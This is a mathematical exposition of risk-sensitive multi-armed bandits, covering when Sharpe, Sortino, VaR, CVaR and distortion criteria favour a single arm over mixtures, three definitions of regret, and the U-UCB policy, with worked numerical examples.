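Both ratios have the form $(\mu - r)/D$. The denominator $D$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon+\sigma^2}$ for the Sharpe ratio and $\sqrt{\varepsilon+s}$ for the Sortino ratio. The numerator is linear over mixtures. The denominator is concave: a mixture's variance is at least the average variance, its semi-variance equals the average semi-variance, and the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots. In both cases

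$$D(F_p) \ge \sum_i p_i\, D(F_i).$$

A criterion is quasiconvex if, for every number $c$, the set of distributions with $U(F) \le c$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Take $c \ge 0$ and suppose that every arm in a mixture has a ratio of at most $c$. Then $\mu_i - r \le c\,D(F_i)$ for each arm, and averaging over the arms gives

$$\mu_p - r \;\le\; c\sum_i p_i\, D(F_i) \;\le\; c\,D(F_p).$$

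Dividing by $D(F_p)$ shows that the mixture's ratio is also at most $c$. If all means are at least $r$, no ratio is negative, so only $c \ge 0$ matters and both ratios are quasiconvex.

A and B have Sharpe ratios of 2.83 and 0.75. Their equal mixture has a ratio of $0.65/\sqrt{0.7975} = 0.73$, slightly below B's. The mixture's ratio is this low because B has a large variance and the difference between the two means adds more.

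Neither ratio is convex. Suppose we mix C equally with an arm that always gives the target reward, 0.5, and has Sharpe and Sortino ratios of 0. C's Sharpe ratio is 0.91, so the two arms average 0.46, but the mixture's Sharpe ratio is higher, at 0.54. The mixture's Sortino ratio is 0.97, also above the arms' average of 0.69. Mixing halves C's excess reward but also shrinks the denominator, so each ratio falls by less than half.

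The squared ratios are convex. For $v > 0$, $u^2/v$ is jointly convex in $u$ and $v$ and decreases as $v$ rises. Here $u = \mu - r$ is linear over mixtures and $v = D^2$ is linear or concave, so $(\mu-r)^2/D^2$ is convex. When all the means are at least $r$, squaring preserves the ranking, which gives a second proof that the ratios are quasiconvex. The proof fails when the means are below the target $r$, because squaring then reverses the ranking.

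### When every arm falls short of the target

The second step of the proof above fails for negative $c$, because multiplying the inequality for the denominators by a negative number reverses it. The result itself is also false for negative $c$.

Set $r = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and take two arms that always pay −0.5 and −1.5. Mixing them equally improves both ratios:

| | Always −0.5 | Always −1.5 | Half of each |
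|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Below-target semi-variance | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Sharpe ratio | −5 | −15 | −1.96 |
| Sortino ratio | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

The mixture loses more on average than the first arm and never gives a higher reward, yet it has the highest Sharpe ratio and the highest Sortino ratio. Its Sharpe ratio rises because mixing adds variance, and a larger denominator brings a negative ratio closer to zero. Its Sortino ratio rises because the denominator is a square root. The mixture's semi-variance is the average of the arms' semi-variances, but the square root of that average (with $\varepsilon$ included) is 1.12, while the average of the square roots is 1.01.

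Lowering the target to −2 turns the losses into positive excess rewards. The arms' Sharpe ratios become 15 and 5, and the mixture's becomes 1.96, which is below both. Only the sign of the numerator has changed; the arms and the variance created by mixing are the same as before.

Cassel and colleagues state the restriction $\mu \ge r$ in their 2018 paper only in an appendix table, beside the formulas for $h$. The main text calls both ratios quasiconvex without it. The journal version also calls both ratios quasiconvex, and it allows any real $r$. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but quasiconvexity can still fail. With a target of 1, arms that always pay 0.75 and 0.25 have Sharpe ratios of −2.5 and −7.5, while an equal mixture has a higher ratio than either, −1.86. To prove that mixtures do worse than the best arm, the journal version replaces the mixture's denominator with the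 average of the arms' denominators, which is smaller. This gives an upper bound on the mixture's ratio only if its numerator isn't negative.

The restriction in the appendix can be weakened to require only that one arm in the mixture have a mean of at least $r$. The largest ratio among the arms is then at least zero, so it can serve as $c$ in the proof even if other arms have means below $r$. An arm whose reward is always $r$ would guarantee this condition, as a risk-free investment does when the target is its return. Without such an arm, the learner can't verify the condition at the start because it depends on the unknown means.

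### Convexity has another meaning in finance

In finance, a convex risk measure is convex over outcomes. Let $R$ be a measure of risk for which higher is worse, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the returns on two assets in the same period. Convexity then means

$$R(\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y) \le \lambda R(X) + (1-\lambda)R(Y), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The left side is the risk of a portfolio with a share $\lambda$ in one asset and the rest in the other. *Decomposable sums and their implications on naturally quasiconvex risk measures* (2022) interprets the condition to mean that the risk of a diversified position can't exceed the weighted sum of the separate risks. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) credits the characterisation of this property to Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002) and Föllmer and Schied (2002).

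Both fields call entropic risk convex, but they mean different things by it. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives it as an example of a convex risk measure, using the sign convention in which higher values are worse. Under the convention used here, it is concave over outcomes, so it rewards diversification, and convex over mixtures, so it penalises alternating between arms.

Arms B and C show how much the two operations can differ. With $\theta = 1$, the average of their sure payments is 0.627. If B and C were independent assets, a portfolio split equally between them would be worth 1.096. If B's windfall always arrived in the same period as C's loss, the portfolio would always pay 1.5 and so be worth 1.5. Pulling each arm half the time is worth 0.517 in both cases.

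Wang and Wu prove that this conflict holds for a large class of criteria. If adding a constant to every reward adds a constant to the criterion, then the criterion can be convex over both outcomes and mixtures only if it is a multiple of the mean.

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, treat the two properties separately. They minimise risk, so their concavity in the probability distribution corresponds to convexity over mixtures here. They note that it helps to show that a decision-maker doesn't need to randomise. One measure with both properties is conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst fraction $\alpha$, it equals

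$$\max_{z}\left\{z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(z-X,0)]\right\}.$$

For each fixed $z$ the expression in braces is linear over mixtures, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

Neither kind of convexity implies the other, even if convexity over mixtures is weakened to quasiconvexity. Value-at-risk, a low percentile of the rewards, isn't a convex risk measure in finance, but Cassel and colleagues prove that it is quasiconvex over mixtures. It isn't convex over mixtures, however. If one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, a mixture with 4% of the first has a fifth percentile of 1, which is above 0.96, the weighted average of the two arms' fifth percentiles.

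This example also shows that a familiar shortcut from finance, inferring convexity from quasiconvexity, fails for mixtures. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* explains that the two properties are equivalent over outcomes for a translation-invariant measure, meaning one where a sure payment changes the risk by exactly its own amount. An analyst can add cash to one asset until both are equally risky, apply quasiconvexity and then subtract the cash from the portfolio. Value-at-risk is also translation invariant, but adding cash to only one arm changes the shape of the mixture, so the analyst can't simply subtract the cash afterwards.

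Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's criterion, the mean minus the standard semideviation, is the reverse case. The value of averaged outcomes is never below the average of their separate values, so the criterion favours diversification. It is also consistent with second-degree stochastic dominance. But it isn't quasiconvex over mixtures. For example, one arm gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another gives 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Their means are 1 and 0.89 and their semideviations are 0.707 and 0.598, so they score 0.293 and 0.292. An equal mixture has mean 0.945 and semideviation 0.642, so it scores 0.303, more than either arm.

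Cassel and colleagues report finding no known risk criterion that isn't linear, convex or quasiconvex, and in the journal version they assume throughout that no mixture beats the best arm. The semideviation example shows that this assumption excludes at least one reasonable risk-averse criterion. The assumption holds for the six criteria here, except for the two ratios when every arm is below the target.

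### The six criteria compared

The last two columns use arms A and B with $r = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = \theta = 1$, as before.

| Criterion | Formula for $h$ | Shape over mixtures | Average of A's and B's scores | Score of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative semi-variance | $-s$ | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic risk | $-\frac{1}{\theta}\log w$ | Convex | 0.999 | 0.994 |
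| Negative variance | $\mu^2 - q$ | Convex | −0.725 | −0.788 |
| Mean-variance | $\mu + \rho(\mu^2 - q)$ | Convex | 0.425 | 0.363 |
| Sharpe ratio | $(\mu-r)/\sqrt{\varepsilon+q-\mu^2}$ | Quasiconvex if an arm's mean reaches $r$ | 1.79 | 0.73 |
| Sortino ratio | $(\mu-r)/\sqrt{\varepsilon+s}$ | Quasiconvex if an arm's mean reaches $r$ | 6.5 | 6.5 |

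## When keeping to one arm is best, and when alternating is better

The best fixed mixture isn't always the best policy. Someone who knows every arm's distribution can also choose each arm in light of the rewards so far, and over a few rounds this can score higher than any fixed mixture. The oracle policy for $T$ rounds is the best policy such a person could follow,

$$\pi^*(T) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(\hat F_T)\bigr].$$

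The oracle knows the distributions but can't foresee the rewards. When $U$ is the mean, it pulls the arm with the highest mean in every round, because each reward counts the same whatever the others are. Under a risk criterion, the effect of the next reward depends on the rewards already received.

### VaR, CVaR and a problem with two rounds

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$, with $0<\alpha<1$, is a percentile of the rewards:

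$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(F) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(F) = \text{VaR}_\alpha(F) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\text{VaR}_\alpha(F)} F(y)\,dy.$$

Higher values of VaR and CVaR are better, despite their names. Arm C from the earlier examples gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.2$ its VaR is 2 and its CVaR is 0, because the worst fifth of its outcomes is half losses of 2 and half gains of 2. If the loss grew from 2 to 200, the VaR would still be 2 but the CVaR would fall to −99.

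Cassel and colleagues use CVaR over two rounds to show that the oracle may switch arms. With two rewards and $\alpha$ below one half, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the record lies entirely in the smaller reward, so the score is $\min(X_1, X_2)$. Suppose a steady arm pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4, and a risky arm pays 0 or 8 with equal probability. The oracle starts with the steady arm, and what it does next depends on the result:

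- After a 2, the score can't rise above 2. The steady arm guarantees that score, while the risky arm would give an average of 1, so the oracle stays.
- After an 8, the score is simply the second reward. The risky arm has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5, so the oracle switches.

This policy has an expected score of 2.5. Pulling the steady arm twice gives 2.375, pulling the risky arm twice gives 2, and tossing a fair coin before each pull gives 1.97.

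The example shows that the oracle's first pull doesn't always go to the arm with the highest mean, although Cassel and colleagues write that it does. The risky arm has the higher mean, but no policy that starts with it can score more than 2, because the first reward is 0 half the time.

### The long-run theorem

As the number of rounds grows, the oracle policy soon becomes impractical to compute, since the best next arm can depend on every reward so far. Cassel and colleagues therefore study the long run. They evaluate a policy by the limit inferior of $U(\hat F_t)$, the lowest level that the score keeps returning to. For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0 and another always gives 1, and a learner alternates between them in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The average reward keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so its limit inferior is 1/3.

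The theorem requires $U$ to be continuous on the set of mixtures $F_p$ and each arm's empirical distribution to converge to its true distribution. Under these conditions, some fixed mixture is optimal in the long run, even compared with policies that adapt to the rewards. If $U$ is also quasiconvex, keeping to a single arm is optimal.

1. Take a sequence of rounds along which the score approaches its limit inferior. The fractions of pulls that have gone to each arm may keep changing, but they always lie in the simplex, the set of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The simplex is closed and bounded, so some of these rounds form an infinite subsequence along which the fractions converge to some $p$.
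2. Along that subsequence, the record $\hat F_t$ converges to the mixture $F_p$. If the learner pulls an arm infinitely often, the rewards from that arm converge to its true distribution. If the learner pulls it only finitely often, its fraction goes to zero and its rewards no longer matter.
3. By continuity, the score along the subsequence converges to $U(F_p)$. The limit $p$ may depend on luck, but $U(F_p)$ can't exceed the value of the best mixture, $U(F_{p^*})$. A best mixture exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum.
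4. A learner can reach this value by choosing an arm at random in every round with probabilities $p^*$. The fractions then converge to $p^*$, and the score converges to $U(F_{p^*})$.
5. If $U$ is quasiconvex, no mixture is worth more than the best arm in it, so $p^*$ can put all its weight on one arm. The single arms are the corners of the simplex, and a quasiconvex function on a simplex peaks at a corner.

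In the example with the steady and risky arms, the advantage of adapting disappears in the long run. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the steady arm has a CVaR of 2 and the risky arm 0. CVaR is continuous here and convex over mixtures, so always pulling the steady arm is optimal.

Both conditions depend on how we measure the distance between distributions. The largest vertical gap between two distribution functions is a natural choice because the empirical distribution always converges to the true one in this distance, but the mean isn't continuous in it. For example, moving a probability of $1/n$ from a reward of 0 to a reward of $n$ changes the distribution function by only $1/n$ but raises the mean by 1. Cassel and colleagues therefore add to the distance the differences in any expectations the criterion uses, such as $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ for mean-variance. The theorem then applies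 to all six criteria whenever those expectations are finite, although for the Sharpe and Sortino ratios, the part about keeping to one arm can fail when every arm's mean reward is below the target.

When two arms tie for best, splitting pulls between them can be worse than keeping to either one. With $\rho = 1$, an arm that always pays 0 has a mean-variance of 0, and so does an arm with mean 2 and variance 2. A learner who divides the pulls equally between them gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, for a score of −1.

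### When the criterion jumps

VaR can fail to be continuous. If an arm never gives rewards in some interval, its distribution function is flat there. When the height of the flat part is exactly $\alpha$, a tiny change in the distribution can move the percentile from one end of the interval to the other. Cassel and colleagues use this to build a criterion for which no fixed mixture is optimal:

$$U(F) = \text{VaR}_{0.1}(F) + \text{VaR}_{0.9}(F).$$

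With probability 0.1, the first arm gives a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it gives a reward spread evenly between 5 and 50. The second arm always pays 5. On its own, the first arm has a 10th percentile of 1 and a 90th percentile of 45, so it scores 46. Any positive share of the second arm pushes the proportion of rewards below 1 under 10%, and the 10th percentile jumps to 5. For a share $p$ of at most 8/9, the score is

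$$5 + \frac{45 - 50p}{1-p}.$$

A share of 10% scores 49.44 and a share of 1% scores 49.95. The score approaches 50 as the share shrinks toward zero, but a share of exactly zero scores 46, so there is no best share.

An adaptive policy does reach 50. The learner pulls the second arm in the first round, and again whenever one more reward below 1 would bring the proportion of such rewards to 10%. In all other rounds the learner pulls the first arm. This keeps the 10th percentile of the record from ever falling below 5. The first arm gives low rewards only 10% of the time, so the second arm only has to offset chance fluctuations. Its share of the pulls shrinks to zero, and the 90th percentile rises to 45.

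The learner doesn't need to look at the rewards. Giving the second arm about $t^{2/3}$ of the first $t$ pulls also works, because the number of low rewards varies by chance by only about $\sqrt{t}$, which is much less than $t^{2/3}$. The second arm's share of the pulls needs to shrink slowly to zero, which a fixed mixture can't provide.

In a second example from Cassel and colleagues, a best fixed mixture exists, but another policy beats it. The criterion is a variant of the 10th percentile, plus a bonus of 5 if the record contains any reward of a kind that only the first arm gives. Pulling the first arm once secures the bonus, and pulling the second arm from then on brings the total to 15, while no fixed mixture scores more than 10. This criterion is also discontinuous, since one such reward in a million earns the whole bonus.

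### Why VaR alone still favours one arm

VaR on its own has the same jumps, yet Cassel and colleagues prove that keeping to one arm is always optimal for it in the long run. VaR is quasiconvex, so no fixed mixture of arms beats the best arm. The proof must also show that no adaptive policy does better.

Let $v$ be the highest VaR of any arm. Every arm gives a reward of $v$ or less with probability at least $\alpha$, because otherwise its VaR would be above $v$. The next reward therefore has at least that chance of being $v$ or less, whichever arm the learner pulls. To do better than $v$ in the long run, the learner would have to keep the proportion of such rewards below $\alpha$ from some point on. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the size of random fluctuations, rules this out. The proportion returns to $\alpha$ or more infinitely often, and each time it does, the VaR of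 the record is at most $v$.

In the example with two percentiles, the learner could keep fewer than 10% of rewards below 1 because the second arm never gives such rewards. This helps only because the learner also wants the first arm's high 90th percentile. If the objective were the 10th percentile alone, always pulling the second arm would give 5, and no policy would do better.

The limit inferior scores a discontinuous criterion severely. If the learner pulls only the first arm, the 10th percentile at a late round is about equally likely to be close to 1 or close to 5, so the expected score at that round is about 48, while the limit inferior is 46. For continuous criteria, the gap between the two disappears in the long run if technical conditions on the tails hold.

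### Distortion riskmetrics

The first half of the theorem also covers continuous criteria under which a mixture of arms can score better than any single arm, such as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's mean minus the standard semideviation. Cassel and colleagues had found no such criterion and suggested extending their framework if an interesting one were found.

Tatlı and colleagues found further examples in 2025 among distortion riskmetrics, a family of criteria that reweight probabilities before averaging. For rewards that are never negative, a distortion riskmetric has the form

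$$U_h(F) = \int_0^\infty h\bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr)\,dx, \qquad h(0) = 0,$$

where the distortion function $h$ maps $[0,1]$ to itself. With $h(u) = u$ this is the mean. With $h(u) = u(1-u)$ it is the Gini deviation, which equals half the expected difference between two independent rewards.

*Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best policy depends on the shape of $h$. If $h$ is convex, then at every $x$ the distorted probability for a mixture is at most the weighted average of those for the arms. Integrating over $x$ shows that $U_h$ is convex over mixtures, so a single arm is optimal. If $h$ is strictly concave, the inequality reverses, and a mixture is optimal for some sets of arms. For instance, if two different arms have the same score, every mixture of them scores higher than either. With $h(u) = \sqrt{u}$, an arm that always pays 1 scores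 1, and so does an arm that pays 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. An equal mixture of the two scores $\sqrt{0.625} + \sqrt{0.125} \approx 1.14$.

When higher rewards are better, a concave $h$ is risk-seeking, because it gives extra weight to the chance of a large reward, and a convex $h$ is risk-averse. Subtracting the Gini deviation from the mean gives $h(u) = u - u(1-u) = u^2$, which is convex. This criterion is the expected value of the smaller of two independent rewards. CVaR as defined above also has a convex $h$. So within this family, keeping to one arm is best when spread is penalised. The semideviation criterion is better evidence that a cautious person might want to alternate.

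Tatlı and colleagues list CVaR with the concave function $h(u) = \min\{u/(1-\alpha), 1\}$, which averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. They report that a single arm is optimal for it, but their table covers only arms that pay 0 or 1. For such arms, $U_h$ is $h$ applied to the probability of a 1, so the arm most likely to pay 1 is best whenever $h$ never decreases. With other rewards, a mixture can beat every single arm. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the two arms in the square-root example again score 1 each, while an equal mixture scores 1.25.

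*Preference-centric Bandits* gives two examples of why someone might want spread, but neither is fully convincing. A trader may hold a straddle, a pair of options that pays more the further a price moves in either direction, but the trader can treat the payout as the reward and maximise its mean, which takes only one arm. A security patrol may want its routes to be unpredictable, but that is a requirement on its choices, not on its rewards.

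Mixing arms can beat keeping to one only when the criterion applies to the whole record. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, use cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that also distorts probabilities. They score the arm chosen in each round separately and add up the scores. No mix of arms can average a higher score than the best arm, so their benchmark is a single best action whatever the shape of the distortion.

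### Learning the weights

Suppose the goal is to maximise the Gini deviation, and two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. On their own they score $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The best mixture gives the first arm 80% of the pulls and the second 20%. A reward of 1 then has probability 0.5, and the score is 0.25. An algorithm that correctly identifies the better single arm and keeps to it will always be 0.01 below the optimum. An even split scores 0.2275, which is worse than the first arm alone.

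Tatlı and colleagues tested their algorithms, which choose from a grid of mixtures whose weights are multiples of a small step $\varepsilon$, on these two arms. The simplest is RS-ETC-M, an explore-then-commit method. The learner first pulls every arm equally often, for a total number of rounds proportional to $\log T$, and records each arm's empirical distribution. It then finds the mixture on the grid that would score highest if these distributions were exact, and spends the remaining rounds bringing the arms' shares of pulls to those weights. To set the length of the first phase, the learner must know the gap in score between the best and second-best mixtures on the grid, which is rarely possible in practice.

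RS-UCB-M doesn't need this gap. After some initial pulls of every arm, the learner repeats three steps:

1. For each arm, form the set of distributions that are close to its empirical distribution, where distance is the area between the two distribution functions. The allowed distance shrinks like $\sqrt{\log T/\tau}$ after $\tau$ pulls of the arm.
2. Find the mixture on the grid with the highest score when each arm has the most favourable distribution in its set. If the previous choice still ties for best, keep it, because switching between two optimal mixtures could produce a third that isn't optimal.
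3. Pull the arm that is furthest behind its intended share.

The second step requires a search over distributions, which is slow. The CE-UCB-M variant uses the empirical distributions directly and adds a bonus for uncertainty. All three algorithms need to know $T$ in advance. The later *Preference-centric Bandits* adds a version that doesn't need $T$ and refines the grid as data accumulate.

In simulations with the two arms above, averaged over 1,000 runs, RS-UCB-M had lower regret than RS-ETC-M. Tatlı and colleagues attribute this to RS-ETC-M exploring all arms equally, so it pulls some more often than the best mixture requires. With two to six arms and 300,000 rounds, RS-UCB-M's advantage tended to grow with the number of arms.

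The guarantees are much weaker for mixtures than for single arms. Regret here is the value of the best mixture minus the expected value of the mixture the learner has pulled. For the mean with rewards of 0 or 1, RS-ETC-M has regret of order $\log T/T$, and RS-UCB-M has a bound of order $(\log T/T)^{1/4}$. For the Gini deviation, both bounds are roughly $T^{-1/(\beta+1)}$, ignoring logarithms, where the gap between the two best mixtures on the grid shrinks like $\varepsilon^\beta$. With two arms, the score is flat near its peak, so this gap is at most of order $\varepsilon^2$. Therefore $\beta$ is at least 2, and the guaranteed rate is no better than $T^{-1/3}$. At a million rounds, $T^{-1/3}$ is 0.01, while $\log T/T$ is about 0.000014.

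The constants are also large. With a million rounds, the allowed distance in RS-UCB-M is about $650/\sqrt{\tau}$. Two distributions on $[0,1]$ are never more than 1 apart, so an arm's set excludes no distributions until the learner has pulled that arm about 420,000 times.

These rates reflect the difficulty of finding the best mixture. A learner looking for one arm chooses among $K$ options with fixed gaps between them, and about $\log T$ pulls of each inferior arm are enough to rule it out. Mixtures form a continuum, so some are always almost as good as the best one, and a finer grid makes the gaps smaller. To compare mixtures, the learner also needs each arm's whole distribution, because the value of a mixture can't be computed from the arms' separate scores. And an arm that belongs in the best mixture needs a fixed share of all the pulls, so $\log T$ pulls of it are far too few.

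In the example, though, the bound is probably far too pessimistic. Suppose the learner pulls each arm 100,000 times in a million rounds, estimates the two probabilities and then chooses weights intended to make rewards of 0 and 1 equally likely. The resulting probability of a 1 will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.00125. The loss is the square of this error, or about 0.0000016. The exploration adds no loss, because the best weights require more than 100,000 pulls of each arm anyway.

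This shortcut works only if the learner knows that both arms belong in the mixture. If the best policy is a single arm, giving 10% of the pulls to another arm causes a loss that never goes away. A general algorithm has to determine whether an arm should get a small share of the pulls or none, and the two cases require very different amounts of exploration. Tatlı and colleagues prove no general lower bound on the regret, so they leave open how low it can go.

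## Regret and upper confidence bounds for a general criterion

When no mixture of arms beats the best single arm, the learner only has to find that arm. An upper confidence bound policy can find it under a wide range of criteria, and the number of times it pulls inferior arms grows only like $\log T$, as in the ordinary bandit problem. The regret from those pulls is harder to define. When the criterion is the mean, each pull of an inferior arm adds a fixed amount to the regret. Under a risk criterion, the pull also changes the spread of all the rewards collected, and researchers have used three definitions of regret that treat this effect differently.

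### Three definitions of regret

Write $F_*$ for the best arm's distribution, $\Delta_i = U(F_*) - U(F_i)$ for the gap of arm $i$, and

$$\bar F_T = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\tau_i(T)}{T}\,F_i$$

for the true mixture of the arms pulled. This mixture depends on how often the learner pulled each arm, but it replaces the rewards that happened to come up with the distributions they came from.

- Stream regret is $\mathbb{E}[U(\hat F^*_T)] - \mathbb{E}[U(\hat F_T)]$, where $\hat F^*_T$ is the oracle's record of rewards and $\hat F_T$ is the learner's.
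- Proxy regret is $U(F_*) - \mathbb{E}[U(\bar F_T)]$.
- Per-arm regret is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)]$.

All three are losses per round. Many papers report per-arm regret as a total, which is $T$ times larger.

For a linear criterion the three are equal. Once the learner has chosen an arm, the next reward follows that arm's distribution, so $\hat F_T$ and $\bar F_T$ have the same expectation. A linear $U$ then gives them the same expected score, which is the average of the arms' scores weighted by expected pulls. The oracle therefore always pulls the best arm. Negative semi-variance is the only one of the six criteria for which this argument always holds.

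For a convex criterion, proxy regret is at least per-arm regret, because $U(\bar F_T) \le \sum_i \frac{\tau_i(T)}{T}U(F_i)$. If a learner divides its pulls equally between arms A and B from the earlier examples, its per-arm regret under mean-variance with $\rho=1$ is 0.465 and its proxy regret is 0.528. The difference is the variance added by pulling arms with different means.

The Sharpe ratio is only quasiconvex, so the per-arm regret can be smaller or larger than the proxy regret. Splitting pulls equally between A and B gives a per-arm regret of 1.04 and a proxy regret of 2.10. Splitting them between arm C and an arm that always pays the target of 0.5 gives a per-arm regret of 0.46 and a proxy regret of 0.37.

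Cassel and colleagues aim to bound stream regret, using proxy regret as an intermediate step. They reject per-arm regret because it can underestimate the loss. Sani and colleagues also score the rewards actually received, but compare them with a sequence of rewards from the best arm rather than an oracle's rewards. Tatlı and colleagues use proxy regret, with the best mixture as the benchmark. Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee use per-arm regret in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2014), as do Xi, Tao and Zhou in *Near-Optimal MNL Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (2021). Dey and colleagues also use it.

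Zimin and colleagues object that stream regret, which scores the whole record of rewards, can penalize a learner for switching between equally good arms. Whether that is a fault depends on who bears the risk. Stream regret suits a fund manager, whose clients bear the variation in the whole record, including any caused by switching. In a clinical trial, each patient receives one treatment once and is unaffected if the doctor alternates between treatments that are equally good for each patient, so per-arm regret is more suitable.

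### The U-UCB policy

Cassel and colleagues' policy, U-UCB, estimates each arm's score by applying $U$ to the arm's empirical distribution, and then adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is based on two conditions, which together bound how far the empirical distribution may be from the true one and how much an error of that size can change the score.

The continuity condition requires constants $b>0$ and $q\ge 1$ such that

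$$|U(F)-U(G)| \le b\,(d + d^{\,q}), \qquad d = \lVert F-G\rVert,$$

for every mixture $F$ of the arms and every distribution $G$. (Here $q$ is an exponent, not the second moment.) The concentration condition requires a constant $a>0$ such that, after $n$ pulls of arm $i$,

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\lVert \hat F_{i}-F_i\rVert \ge x\bigr) \le 2e^{-a n x^2}.$$

The distance $\lVert F-G\rVert$ can differ from one criterion to another. For mean-variance, Cassel and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the points $(\mathbb{E}[X], \mathbb{E}[X^2])$ of the two distributions. If the estimate of the mean is off by $e$ and the estimate of the second moment by $f$, the score is off by

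$$(1+2\rho\mu)\,e - \rho f + \rho e^2.$$

Mean-variance has $q=2$ because of the term $\rho e^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the concentration condition follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent bounded variables lies far from its expectation.

The policy then works as follows.

1. Pull every arm once.
2. In round $t$, compute $z = c\log t/(an)$ for each arm, where $n$ is the arm's number of pulls so far and $c>2$ is a constant that the learner chooses.
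3. Give each arm the index
$$U(\hat F_i) + 2b\max\{\sqrt{z},\; z^{q/2}\}.$$
4. Pull the arm with the highest index, update its empirical distribution and return to step 2.

When the criterion is the mean and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the constants are $b=\tfrac12$, $q=1$ and $a=2$. With $c=4$, the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, so U-UCB is identical to the UCB1 policy of Auer and colleagues.

When $q=2$ and $z$ exceeds 1, the bonus is $2bz$ instead of $2b\sqrt z$, so an arm with few pulls gets a larger bonus. For mean-variance with $a=\tfrac12$ and $c=3$, this applies at round one million to any arm pulled fewer than 83 times. The larger bonus hardly matters for rewards between 0 and 1, because when $z$ exceeds 1, $2b\sqrt z$ is already larger than any possible difference between two arms' scores. It matters more when rewards are unbounded, because a few extreme rewards can make the estimated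 mean very inaccurate, which makes the squared error $e^2$ large.

### How many pulls U-UCB wastes

If arm $i$ has a gap of at most $4b$, U-UCB's expected number of pulls of it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)] \le \frac{16\,c\,b^2}{a\,\Delta_i^2}\log T + \frac{c+6}{c-2}.$$

The proof follows the one for UCB1, with estimated scores in place of average rewards. Once the learner has pulled arm $i$ more than $16cb^2\log T/(a\Delta_i^2)$ times, the arm's bonus is at most half its gap. The learner then pulls arm $i$ again only if the estimated score of arm $i$ or of the best arm is off by more than that arm's bonus. The probability of such an error in round $t$ is at most $8/t^{c-1}$, and because $c>2$, the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

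The bound on pulls gives a bound on proxy regret. The mixture $\bar F_T$ differs from $F_*$ only through the pulls of inferior arms, and the continuity condition limits how much that difference can lower the score. With $D$ as the largest distance between any two arms,

$$\text{proxy regret} \le \frac{b\,(1+D^{\,q-1})}{T}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\lVert F_i-F_*\rVert\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i(T)],$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm. For fixed arms this is of order $K\log T/T$.

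The theorem assumes that only one arm is best. If two arms tie for best, U-UCB may keep splitting its pulls between them. Its per-arm regret still falls like $\log T/T$, but its proxy regret may not fall to zero, since a mixture of two equally good arms can be worse than either.

### From proxy regret to stream regret

Stream regret differs from proxy regret in two ways:

$$\text{stream} - \text{proxy} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[U(\bar F_T)-U(\hat F_T)\bigr] + \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(\hat F^*_T)\bigr]-U(F_*)\Bigr).$$

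The expectation on the left of the sum is the effect of chance in the learner's rewards. The bracket on the right is how much an oracle with $T$ rounds outperforms the best arm's true score. Either term can be nonzero. For example, if the learner pulls only one arm, the empirical variance of its rewards is on average $(1-1/T)\sigma^2$, so its expected mean-variance is $\rho\sigma^2/T$ higher than the arm's true value.

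For every policy, the gap between the expected scores of $\hat F_T$ and $\bar F_T$ is at most

$$4bK\sqrt{\frac{\log(KT)}{aT}}$$

once $T$ is large enough. Cassel and colleagues prove this by bounding the distance between the two distributions and applying the continuity condition. The same bound covers the oracle, so the stream regret of U-UCB is at most of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. This is much weaker than the bound on proxy regret. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ is about 270 times as large as $\log T/T$.

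The argument is wasteful because it counts every chance error as a loss, when lucky errors offset unlucky ones. For a linear criterion they cancel exactly. For other criteria they nearly cancel if $U$ is smooth, meaning that close to any mixture $F$ it is almost linear:

$$\bigl|U(G)-U(F)-\partial U(F)\cdot(G-F)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert G-F\rVert^2.$$

Here $\partial U(F)$ is the derivative of $U$ at $F$, a linear function of the change $G-F$. Typical errors are of size $1/\sqrt T$. If their linear effect averages to zero, the remaining effect is of the order of their squares, $1/T$. All six criteria are smooth when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

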